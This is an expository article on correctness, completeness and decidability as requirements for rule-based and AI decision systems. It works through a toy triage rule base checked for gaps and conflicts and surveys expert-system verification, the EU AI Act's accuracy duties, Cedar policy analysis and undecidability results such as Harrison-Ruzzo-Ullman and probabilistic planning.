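# Correctness, completeness and decidability as requirements for AI decision systems

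## What do correctness, completeness and decidability mean for a system that makes or advises on decisions?

Logicians first defined correctness, completeness and decidability for systems of axioms and proofs. Engineers now also look for these properties in software that makes decisions or advises the people who make them, whether it is a few dozen hand-written rules or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Roughly, a system is correct if it decides as its specification requires, and complete if it has an answer for every case. A question is decidable if some procedure always reaches the right answer to it in finite time. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) mentions two early examples of such decision software: ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments, and CLASS, which supported a bank's decisions on commercial loans.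 Both were expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists.

Correctness, completeness and decidability all have exact meanings, and completeness has at least five. The definitions matter especially here because a claim that is true under one meaning of completeness can be false under another.

### Formal systems, proofs and algorithms

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference. The language fixes which strings of symbols count as statements. Reasoning starts from the axioms, and the rules of inference determine which new statements follow from those already obtained. A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A clerk or a computer can check a proof without insight by comparing each line with the axioms and the rules, and the check ends because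 the list is finite. Finding a proof can be much harder.

Decision rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this is the decision" fit the pattern. The rules serve as axioms, and so do the facts of the case at hand. A toy triage adviser will serve as the worked example from here on. Its input is a patient's age in years and temperature in degrees Celsius, its output is "urgent" or "routine", and it has four rules:

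- R1: temperature at least 39 gives "urgent".
- R2: age at least 65 and temperature at least 38 gives "urgent".
- R3: temperature below 38 gives "routine".
- R4: age below 5 gives "urgent".

For a patient with a temperature of 39.4, the proof of "urgent" has three lines: R1, the fact that the temperature is at least 39, and the conclusion. The conclusion follows from the first two lines by the rule that lets us derive B from "if A then B" and A. A later section runs an automatic check for gaps and conflicts in the four rules.

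An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing gave this idea a mathematical form, an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The definition does not guarantee that an algorithm stops. For example, the instruction to keep adding 1 until the total is negative is clear, but a machine that starts from 0 will follow it for ever.

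### Correctness

A specification states precisely what a system must do, so that people can check the system against it. Let D be the set of inputs that the specification covers, and let S(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for input x. A program P is correct when S(x, P(x)) holds for every x in D. A single failure on an input in D therefore proves that P is incorrect, while successful tests prove that P is correct only if they cover every input in D.

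Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so the same program can be correct against one specification and incorrect against another. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only a list in ascending order, because its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list is then correct. When a system gives advice, its output is the recommendation, so correctness doesn't cover what the doctor or loan officer then does with it unless the specification does.

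Computer scientists also separate partial from total correctness. A program is partially correct if every answer it returns is right, and totally correct if it also returns an answer for every input in D. The distinction matters because a program that never returns anything is partially correct against every specification.

### Decidable and semidecidable questions

Decidability is a property of questions, usually ones with many instances. "Is n a prime number?" has one instance for each n. It is decidable because a program can divide n by every smaller number from 2 upwards and then stop with an answer. A yes-or-no question with a single instance is trivially decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. An individual patient's case therefore can't be undecidable in the technical sense, which applies only to a general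 question about an unlimited number of cases.

A question is semidecidable if some algorithm confirms every yes in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is no. One example is whether a given equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm can try all combinations in order of size. If a solution exists, the search will find it and stop, but if none exists, the search will run for ever without establishing that the answer is no. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 had resisted decades of searching when Andrew Booker found a solution in 2019, with numbers of sixteen digits. Until then, the failed searches were compatible with either answer. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

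If one search stops exactly when the answer is yes, and another stops exactly when the answer is no, the question is decidable. Alternating steps between the two searches always gives an answer, because one of them must stop.

Some logics are decidable and others are not. In *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), the philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer (2025) describes resolution, a method that proves a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. In propositional logic, which joins whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", resolution always terminates. In predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there is", it is guaranteed to terminate only in certain fragments.

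Decidability can concern a decision system's own task or a question about programs in general, and the answers can differ. Whether R1 to R4 yield "urgent" for a given age and temperature is decidable, since a few comparisons settle it. But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever returns "routine" for a patient above 39 degrees. This does not make any particular program's task undecidable or prevent anyone from proving things about that program. Decidability also places no limit on running time, so an algorithm that needs a thousand years still decides its question.

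### Five meanings of "completeness"

The table gives each sense a name of its own.

| Name | What has the property | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | a set of decision rules | every possible case receives a decision |
| Complete theory | a set of axioms | for every statement in its language, the axioms prove the statement or prove its negation |
| Complete calculus | a set of proof rules | whenever a statement follows logically from some premises, a proof leads from the premises to it |
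| Complete verifier | a method for checking systems | whenever a system satisfies the property in question, the method approves it |
| Complete specification | a specification | it leaves out nothing that matters to the people affected |

A statement follows logically from premises if it is true in every structure, real or imaginary, in which the premises are true. Because this definition does not involve proofs, it takes a theorem to establish that a complete calculus exists. The table's last row has no mathematical condition, because what matters to the people affected becomes a statement in a formal language only when somebody writes it as one.

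A system can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. Suppose a lender's system has a single rule, "refuse every application". It has full coverage, is consistent and answers at once. As a theory it is incomplete, since neither "the applicant has a job" nor its negation follows from the rule, but that doesn't matter here. The system is even correct against the specification "every applicant receives an answer within a minute", so the fault lies in the specification, which is incomplete.

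If the rule were instead "if income is at least 30,000 euros, approve", the system would reach no decision for an applicant who earns 20,000 euros. The proof rules of standard logic form a complete calculus, which means they can derive everything that follows from the premises. No decision about this applicant follows from the premises, so a better reasoning engine would not fill the gap in the decision rules.

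Completeness is also of little use without consistency. A theory is consistent if no contradiction can be derived from it. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement and its negation, which makes it trivially complete. A set of decision rules is consistent if no case receives two incompatible decisions. But "approve" and "refuse" contradict each other only if the rule base includes an axiom that rules out having both, and a programmer may well forget to include it.

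A sound verifier never approves a system that violates the property being checked, and a complete one never rejects a system that satisfies it. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete, so a buyer should want to know about both. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft specification from the international standards bodies for checking AI systems, defines the terms this way. These exact definitions are preferable to a looser gloss two sentences earlier in the same clause, which more or less swaps the terms by connecting soundness with finding all valid behaviours and completeness with finding all invalid ones.

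### Why Gödel's two theorems do not conflict

In his 1929 doctoral thesis, Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic, the standard form of predicate logic, has a complete calculus. In 1931 he published a proof that any consistent theory is incomplete if it contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, meaning that some statement can be neither proved nor refuted in the theory. The two results are compatible because the completeness theorem is about proof rules and the incompleteness theorem is about axioms.

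A theory can be incomplete even if it contains no arithmetic. Take three axioms about the relation "comes before": nothing comes before itself; if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c; and of any two different items, one comes before the other. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on obey these axioms and have a first item. The whole numbers, negative ones included, also obey them but have no first item. So neither "there is a first item" nor its negation follows from the axioms, and neither has a proof, which makes the theory incomplete. The calculus is still complete, because completeness requires a proof only for statements that do follow from the axioms.

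The sentence that Gödel constructed for arithmetic is in the same position. It is true of the ordinary numbers but false in some other structure that obeys the same axioms. The completeness theorem guarantees that this other structure exists, because if the sentence were true in every structure that obeys the axioms, the calculus would contain a proof of it from them.

Unlike the theory of order, arithmetic cannot be made complete by adding axioms, so long as the axioms remain consistent and an algorithm can list them. The theory of order becomes complete if one adds that there is no first or last item and that between any two items there is a third.

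### Where the demand comes from

The wish to combine all these properties goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. In 1921 he proposed formalising classical mathematics and proving the resulting systems consistent, using only "finitary" reasoning, which is elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Hilbert's school also worked on completeness, which Paul Bernays had already proved for propositional logic in 1918. In a 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which asks for an algorithm that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true in every structure. Mainzer remarks that Hilbert still shared Leibniz's view that all logical and mathematical problems are decidable in principle. Gödel's theorems of 1931 made the original programme unachievable, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that the decision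 problem has no solution. The programme did give rise to proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs.

Half a century later, software engineers were using much of the same vocabulary with more modest meanings. O'Keefe and O'Leary adopt a definition of verification that Adrion and colleagues gave in 1982 for software in general: "the demonstration of the consistency, completeness and correctness of the software". Engineers who built expert systems in the 1980s turned this into a checklist for rule bases. Consistency mostly meant using one name for one thing. Correctness covered rules with the same conditions and contradictory conclusions, which a logician would call inconsistent. It also covered circular rules, which are chains of reasoning that lead back to their starting point. Checking for circular rules was about as close as the checklist came to Hilbert's concern with procedures that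 finish.

The completeness checks looked for signs of omission, such as an attribute that no rule refers to, a premise that nothing can establish, or a conclusion that leads nowhere. O'Keefe and O'Leary say that no such check can show that the knowledge in a system is complete, and that a checker needs knowledge of the subject to go further. In their example, a description of a living room is incomplete if it has no couch and probably incorrect if it has a bathtub, but only someone who already knows what living rooms contain can tell. That background knowledge then needs to be verified too.

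They also distinguish verification ("building the system right") from validation ("building the right system"), using slogans that engineers still repeat. An expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human expertise, so the model may be wrong even if the software is fully verified. In the table's terms, such a system is correct against an incomplete or mistaken specification.

Mainzer's proposal is more ambitious, since he wants to apply proof theory itself to AI. His chapter *From Mathesis Universalis to Provability, Computability, and Constructivity* (2019) argues for reviving Leibniz's project of a universal formal science, with proof theory as its modern form, and for applying it to the correctness, security and trustworthiness of algorithms. His lecture slides, *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*, begin with disasters: the lethal overdoses that the Therac-25 radiation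 machine gave patients between 1985 and 1987, the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and the Boeing 737 Max. He calls a program correct if someone can verify that it follows a given specification. For this he uses a proof assistant, software in which people develop formal proofs and a small kernel checks every step.

The worked example in the slides is a network switch that passes data from four input ports to four output ports. Engineers describe its arbitration unit, the part that settles competing requests, as two automata, one wired together from the unit's components and one with the intended behaviour. They then prove that both produce the same stream of outputs, working through the timing, priority and arbitration modules separately before combining them. Mainzer adds that digital neural networks are equivalent to suitable automata, so the same method could in principle verify them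 too.

The qualification "in principle" matters because a proof of correctness needs a description of the intended behaviour to compare the system with. The switch had one, but a network that recognises tumours in scans does not, and if engineers could write one out in full they would hardly need to train a network. For self-driving cars, Mainzer suggests taking the description from the law. Engineers would formalise the traffic rules of the 1968 Vienna convention, learn a causal model of how the car behaves, and prove that the model implies the rules. The proof would apply to the car only to the extent that the model is accurate.

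Mainzer's reason for taking the trouble is easier to accept. He argues in the 2025 essay that testing can miss errors and that purely statistical learning is not enough for safety-critical systems. His chapter *Proof and Computation* (2021) also moves from circuit verification through machine learning to certification and responsibility.

### What law and standards ask for

So far, certification does not depend on proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems with "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to make them perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. ("Consistently" here means steadily, not without contradictions.) Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems "as resilient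 as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which they can do with backup or fail-safe plans. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Proof, formal verification and coverage do not appear in the article. A provider could presumably offer a proof as evidence of compliance, but *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guidance page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, instead lists a record of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal difficulties and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

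These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July 2026. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product legislation. One reason the legislators gave was the delay in technical standards meant to help providers comply. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also adds a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess conformity, in which symbolic AI and expert systems have their own code, alongside machine learning and generative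 AI.

The closest thing to an international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 42119-3, the draft with the swapped gloss, which covers verification and validation analysis of AI systems. National bodies had until September 2025 to vote on the final draft, which went back to the committee that October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026, and ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists it as a final draft, not a published specification.

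Publication would not oblige organisations to prove anything. The 2025 text offers guidance on formal methods (mathematical proof and related automated techniques), simulation, and evaluation by statistics and benchmarks, and ISO/IEC leave organisations free to use any one of these or a combination. They add that exact verification of deep neural networks is computationally hard, so a practical method has to balance soundness against completeness. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2025) takes a risk-based approach to testing. Another draft, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Some older safety standards are worded a little more firmly. IEC 61508, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for road vehicles recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems.

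## When can a set of decision rules be checked automatically for gaps, conflicts and endless computation?

A computer can check the triage adviser's rules for gaps and conflicts in a fraction of a second, because the adviser takes two numbers, its rules compare them with fixed limits, and no rule depends on another's conclusion. Many rule bases lack these features, and for them the same check can take far longer or have no algorithm.

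### The triage check

Write a for the patient's age and t for the temperature. The rules then have these conditions:

- R1 (urgent): t ≥ 39
- R2 (urgent): a ≥ 65 and t ≥ 38
- R3 (routine): t < 38
- R4 (urgent): a < 5

A gap is a patient to whom no rule applies, so all four conditions must be false at once:

t < 39, and (a < 65 or t < 38), and t ≥ 38, and a ≥ 5.

A solver is a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. Here the only alternatives are the two sides of the "or". The solver rules out t < 38 because it contradicts t ≥ 38. With a < 65, the formula is true for every patient aged 5 to 64 whose temperature is at least 38 and below 39. The solver returns one of these patients, such as a 40-year-old with a temperature of 38.5, and anyone can confirm by hand that no rule covers this patient.

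Two rules conflict if they apply to the same patient but give different outcomes. Only R3 gives "routine", so the solver tests it against each of the others. R3 and R1 cannot both apply, because the temperature would have to be both below 38 and at least 39. R3 and R2 cannot both apply for the same kind of reason. But R3 and R4 both apply when t < 38 and a < 5, so a three-year-old with a temperature of 37 is classified as both "routine" and "urgent".

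The solver can't say how to repair the rules, because that is a medical decision. Suppose the clinicians decide that children under 5 are always urgent and that a moderate fever between 5 and 64 is routine. They restrict R3 to patients aged at least 5 and add a rule:

- R5 (routine): a ≥ 5 and a < 65 and t ≥ 38 and t < 39

Now the solver looks for a gap again. If R1 and R4 don't apply, then t < 39 and a ≥ 5. If R3 doesn't apply, t must also be at least 38, and if R2 doesn't apply, a must be below 65. These are the conditions of R5, so no gap remains. The solver then tests six pairs of rules for conflicts. R3 can't apply together with R1 or R2 because their temperature conditions are incompatible, or with R4 because their age conditions are. Likewise, R5 is incompatible with R1 on temperature and with R2 and R4 on age. The solver finds no gap or conflict, which proves that the rules cover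 every age and temperature consistently, including values that no tester would have tried.

The proof holds only for the inputs that the formulas describe. If R5 had said "age at most 64" and the hospital later recorded ages with decimals, a patient aged 64.5 with a temperature of 38.5 would fall into a new gap. The check also doesn't cover patients whose temperature hasn't been taken, because the formulas assume that t has a value. The rules would also have passed if the clinicians had made R5 "urgent", so passing is not evidence that either choice is better.

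### Checkers for larger rule bases

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advises on chemotherapy. Each ONCOCIN rule sets one value, such as a dose, in one context, such as a drug within a given chemotherapy. The checker groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, collects every attribute in their conditions, and builds a table with a row for each combination of attribute values. A combination without a rule is a possible gap. When two rules share a combination, the checker reports a conflict if their results differ and a redundancy if they agree. It also reports any rule that repeats another with extra conditions.

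In one example, a program checked seven rules for the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The dose depends on whether the patient's blood counts call for a reduction, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. The program found no rule for two combinations, redundant rules for one and conflicting rules for another. Both gaps and the conflict concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose, and only one of the two conflicting rules reduced it. For a gap, the program drafted the missing rule in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

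While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Conflicts and redundancies usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues give no totals, so it is hard to judge how much the checker improved the advice. But it had an advantage over testing because it could run before the rest of the system worked.

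The checker reports every combination of attribute values that has no rule, even those that make no medical sense, so an expert has to review its reports. One such report did help the team see that several yes-or-no attributes were alternative values of a single attribute. The checker does not examine the program that applies the rules, and it cannot determine whether a dose is right. Its tables double in size with each yes-or-no attribute, so thirty such attributes would need more than a billion rows. A modern solver does not write out the table and can often rule out many combinations in one step.

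The US Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995), a draft handbook, divides larger systems into parts. Engineers prove each part complete and consistent, then prove that every part always supplies the values that the next one needs. The agency tried its procedures with pen and paper on PAMEX, a 327-rule expert system that gives advice on road maintenance, and found programming errors that developers and users had not known about. A computer can easily check a rule base of that size for conflicts, but comparing its rules by hand is tedious because there are up to 53,301 pairs.

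The handbook also unintentionally shows why the check should run on the final code. Its example is an investment adviser program that is required always to suggest an investment. An investor has "discretionary income" if savings exceed $3,000 and the investor owns a boat or a luxury car. The opposite rule should apply if either condition fails, but the printed program has an "and" in place of an "or", so it applies the rule only if both fail. The program therefore reaches no conclusion about discretionary income for an investor with $5,000 and neither possession, or for one with $2,000 and a boat. If these investors also buy lottery tickets, which the program treats as a sign of high risk tolerance, it recommends nothing. The handbook's proof doesn't cover the faulty rule because it concerns a simplified version without the savings condition, but a solver would find the gap at once.

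Designers can also get full coverage without any search by adding a default. *Knowledge Modeling*, a chapter of the same handbook, proves that "ripple-down rules" always give an answer. In such a system, the first rule that fits leads to a list of more specific rules, and a default applies if none of those fits. Every list has a default and the nesting is finite, so every input reaches a conclusion. But the chapter's example sorts vehicles with two, three, four or five axles and has "car" as its overall default, so it would classify a lorry with six axles as a car. Without the default, a checker would have reported a gap here, but it would not detect the wrong answer. A default such as "ask a person" gives the same coverage with less risk.

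### Rules that trigger other rules

The triage rules can't run forever, because each one uses only the patient's data. In many other systems, one rule's conclusion is a condition of another, and the program keeps applying rules until nothing changes. If rules can only add facts and there are N possible facts, the program must stop after at most N additions.

Circular rules are harmless in such a program. Given the rules "whoever needs a specialist gets a referral" and "whoever gets a referral needs a specialist", the program starts from either fact, adds the other and stops. But a program that works backwards from a goal can loop forever unless it keeps track of the goals it is already pursuing. To establish the referral, it tries to establish the need for a specialist, which leads it back to the referral. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a checker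 for Lockheed's expert systems that therefore looks for circular chains as well as gaps and conflicts.

Rules that delete facts can loop in either kind of program. "If the case is open, close it" and "if the case is closed, open it" will alternate for ever. If the number of possible situations is finite, even if enormous, a computer can detect such a loop by checking whether a situation has recurred. If rules can create new records or count without limit, a run may go on for ever without repeating a situation. Engineers can still prove that a particular system stops by finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall for ever, such as the number of unanswered questions.

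*Knowledge Modeling* requires a proof of this kind for systems that move from state to state. In its own example, a simulated driver keeps checking the road and adjusting speed until the desired exit approaches. If the exit never comes, the program runs forever, so the proof would need the extra assumption that the driver eventually nears the exit.

### How the language of the rules affects the check

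Both checks search for a case that makes a formula true. Their cost depends on what the rules' conditions may contain.

| Language | A rule it can express | Checking for gaps and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules | A pregnant patient who takes a blood thinner gets a referral. | Decidable; NP-complete |
| Datalog | A deputy of anyone with access also has access. | Decidable without "not"; undecidable in general with it |
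| Linear arithmetic | Approve if income minus rent minus three instalments is at least 800 euros. | Decidable; NP-complete |
| Real arithmetic | Flag a patient whose weight is at least 30 times the square of their height. | Decidable, but cost grows steeply with the number of variables |
| First-order logic | Exclude a reviewer who has worked with every author of the paper. | Semidecidable: a search confirms the absence of gaps or conflicts, but may run for ever if there is one |
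| Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication | Refuse if x³ + y³ + z³ = 33. | Undecidable: a search finds any gap or conflict, but nothing confirms every absence |

In **propositional rules**, each condition is a combination of yes-or-no attributes. Deciding whether such rules leave a gap is NP-complete, which means that a proposed gap is quick to confirm, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the rule base). The difficulty is mostly in checking for gaps, not conflicts. If every condition is a list of items joined by "and", two rules can conflict only if no item in one list contradicts an item in the other, which a program can check quickly. A gap is a case where every rule's condition fails, and each condition can fail on any of its items, so the number of possible combinations multiplies with each rule.

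**Datalog** rules can use relations between people or things and can refer to their own conclusions. For example, a rule that gives access to the deputy of anyone who has access also gives it to the deputy's deputy. A Datalog program always stops on any particular database, and for a fixed set of rules its running time is polynomial in the amount of data. But no algorithm can decide, for every two Datalog rule sets, whether they reach the same conclusions on all possible databases, even if neither contains "not".

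The triage rules belong to **linear arithmetic**, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers in this language, including statements that use "for all" and "there is". Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that, for some statements of length n, any such algorithm needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a positive constant. The gap and conflict checks avoid this worst case because they only search for one example of a gap or conflict.

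Statements that multiply variables together remain decidable over the **real numbers**, as Alfred Tarski proved. His method replaces a statement containing "there is" with an equivalent one without it. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Repeating this step removes all the variables and leaves a comparison of fixed numbers. General methods can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so they may handle a few variables but not a few dozen.

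In **first-order logic**, rules can use "every" and "some" with arbitrary relations. If a conflict is impossible, a search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of this, because the calculus is complete, meaning that everything that follows logically from the rules has a proof. If a conflict is possible, the search may never end. If only finite populations are considered, a program can find any possible conflict by trying ever larger populations, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can always confirm that a conflict is impossible.

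For rules that use **whole numbers with multiplication**, no checker can always determine whether the rules conflict, because Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Take the rules "approve every application" and "refuse if x³ + y³ + z³ = 33", where x, y and z are whole numbers on the form. They conflict exactly if the equation has a solution, so nobody knew whether the two rules were consistent until a solution was found in 2019. With real numbers the same conflict is easy to find, since x can be the cube root of 33 and the others zero.

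Deciding a single application is still easy. The question about all applications also becomes decidable if the form limits the size of the numbers, because there are then finitely many cases, though perhaps far too many to try.

### Undecidability from simple rules

Even without arithmetic, a rule base can be undecidable if its rules can be applied repeatedly and can create new things. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) shows this for rules about access to computer files. Its model is a table with a row for each user or running program, and a column for each user, program and other object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the object in that column. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or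 destroy rows and columns. For example, a command can let the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. Commands contain no loops and can't test whether a right is absent.

Whether Joe may read a file today is a matter of looking in one cell. Harrison and colleagues instead wanted to know whether any sequence of commands could ever put a given right into a cell that lacked it. If none can, the system is "safe" for that right. They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system, by building a Turing machine out of access rights:

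- Each square of the machine's tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- A user's rights over itself record the symbol on its square. If the machine is currently reading that square, another right records the machine's internal state.
- Each command performs one step of the machine by deleting the old symbol and state and entering new ones.
- When the machine moves past the last square, a command creates a new user.

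The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every machine. Even when the set of commands is fixed, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table if those commands simulate a universal machine, which can run any program.

Safety becomes decidable if commands cannot create users or files, because the table can then take only finitely many forms. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and solving it may take a very long time. Safety is also decidable if every command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues admit that this restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.

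*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's analysis. Their proof about one-operation commands wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, and their argument about leaks to a particular object was faulty. The main theorem still holds, and the paper shows that safety is also undecidable under several other definitions.

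Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but that they have to work on restricted or individual cases. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a case in the same year, a specific system whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size.

Rules can become this complex without anyone intending it, as the card game Magic: The Gathering shows. Many of its cards carry rules of the form "whenever this happens, do that". *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes an arrangement of cards in which two players who follow the rules carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols. Each creature represents a square of the tape. Its type represents the symbol on that square, its strength gives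 the distance from the square being read, and its colour shows on which side it lies.

To read a square, a player must cast a spell that weakens all creatures and kills only the weakest, which stands on the current square. Its death triggers a card that creates a replacement. The designers use other cards to change the triggering card's text to, for instance, "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a white Sliver". This is equivalent to an instruction to replace symbol 1 with symbol 18 and move left. Further spells then adjust every creature's strength to match its new distance from the current square.

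The first player wins if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine the winner of every such game. This holds even though the players have no choices left and the game involves no chance or hidden information. The players can build the position from tournament-legal decks. In an earlier version, some cards made actions optional with the word "may", so a player could stop the machine by declining. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) modifies the construction so that the machine searches for whole-number solutions to an equation containing numbers the players choose. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) concerns another commercial card game.

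### Cedar, a language designed for checking

Amazon gave up some expressive power in Cedar, its language for access rules, so that a solver could analyse every policy. Each policy either permits or forbids an action (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). For example, one policy may let users do anything with a to-do list they own, and another may forbid interns from creating lists.

Cedar settles gaps and conflicts by convention. It denies any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The designers proved both properties in Lean, a proof assistant. They also proved that the shortcut Cedar uses to skip irrelevant policies never skips one that applies. Cedar's validator checks policies against a description of the application's data. The designers proved that a policy that passes will run without the errors the validator is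 meant to exclude, provided the records it refers to exist.

Cedar's validator is optional, and skipping it can be dangerous. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If the policy was meant to forbid a request, that request may go through.

Coverage and consistency are automatic, so it is more useful to check whether a change to the policies alters anyone's access. Cutler and colleagues give an example in which a developer merges the ban on interns into the policy that lets users create lists and see which lists they own. The solver finds that the old policies allow an intern's request to see their own lists, while the new ones refuse it. The developer had meant only to stop interns from creating lists. Translating such a question into logic and solving it took 75.1 milliseconds on average across the team's test policies.

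Several restrictions make it possible to check Cedar policies automatically. Policies have no general loops or side effects, and they can multiply integers only by constants. This last restriction presumably serves speed, since Cedar's integers are 64-bit and multiplying two variables would still be decidable. The designers also had to handle group membership, because team A can't belong to team B while B belongs to A. Without this rule, the solver may report an impossible case as a counterexample. Stating the rule for every team would require a "for all" quantifier, which makes the translation undecidable and causes the solver to time out. The designers instead state it only for the users, teams and other items mentioned in the policies under analysis. The number of these items is finite, and the designers proved that covering them is enough.

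The resulting translation is sound, complete and decidable for comparing policies, so the solver reports "no difference" exactly when two sets of policies agree on every valid request. When Cutler and colleagues published, they had proved this on paper and were still working on the Lean version of the proof. Their proofs also exposed several bugs, and random tests that compared the working program with the Lean model uncovered nearly two dozen more.

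Cedar's analysis is consistent with the theorem of Harrison and colleagues because it checks only one request at a time. The solver covers every possible request and every possible state of the data, but it doesn't follow a sequence of actions, such as an intern gaining access to a list and sharing it with a friend, who then shares it again. To rule out leaks over such sequences, engineers would also have to model how the application changes its data.

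### When choosing the best action is undecidable

All the systems discussed so far apply rules that somebody has written. A planning system has to work out what to do, and that problem can be undecidable. For example, a doctor may have to treat an illness that nobody can observe directly. Each treatment changes the patient's condition with known probabilities, and test results give only uncertain information about that condition. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

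Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, if plans may be of any length, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold, even when the possible states, the actions and their probabilities are known. The later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the time horizon is infinite or open-ended and the decision-maker has only probabilistic information about the current state.

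The problem is already undecidable when there are no observations at all, so that a plan is just a sequence of actions. Let the row vector π list the probability of each starting state, let the matrix Mᵢ contain the transition probabilities for action i, and let the column vector f have a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other. The probability of success after actions i₁ to iₘ is then the product

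π Mᵢ₁ Mᵢ₂ … Mᵢₘ f.

The planner must determine whether any finite sequence makes this product larger than a threshold λ. This problem is semidecidable, since trying all sequences in order of length will find one if it exists.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) shows that the emptiness problem can be undecidable for a system with only seven states and at most six actions, even if only the starting probabilities vary. This is possible because probabilities can have any number of digits, which can serve as unlimited memory.

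Rote's proof uses a puzzle about pairs of words, the Post correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. Given a list of pairs, one has to choose a sequence of them, with repeats allowed, so that the left-hand words joined together spell the same as the right-hand words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking both in order gives "aba" on each side. Rote encodes the two growing words as strings of digits v and w and builds matrices whose product contains the expression

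−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2n)/99,

where n is the number of digits in v. With the digits he uses, this is positive exactly when the two words are the same. Further steps turn the matrices into genuine probabilities and the test "greater than 0" into "greater than 1/7". An algorithm that could solve every planning problem would therefore solve every such puzzle.

Planning can also be undecidable without probabilities. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, considers goals about what several agents know, such as ensuring that Ann learns a secret and Bob doesn't. Whether a plan exists is undecidable even if actions change only what the agents know. The problem remains undecidable if an action's conditions can mention what Ann knows about the facts but not what she knows about Bob's knowledge.

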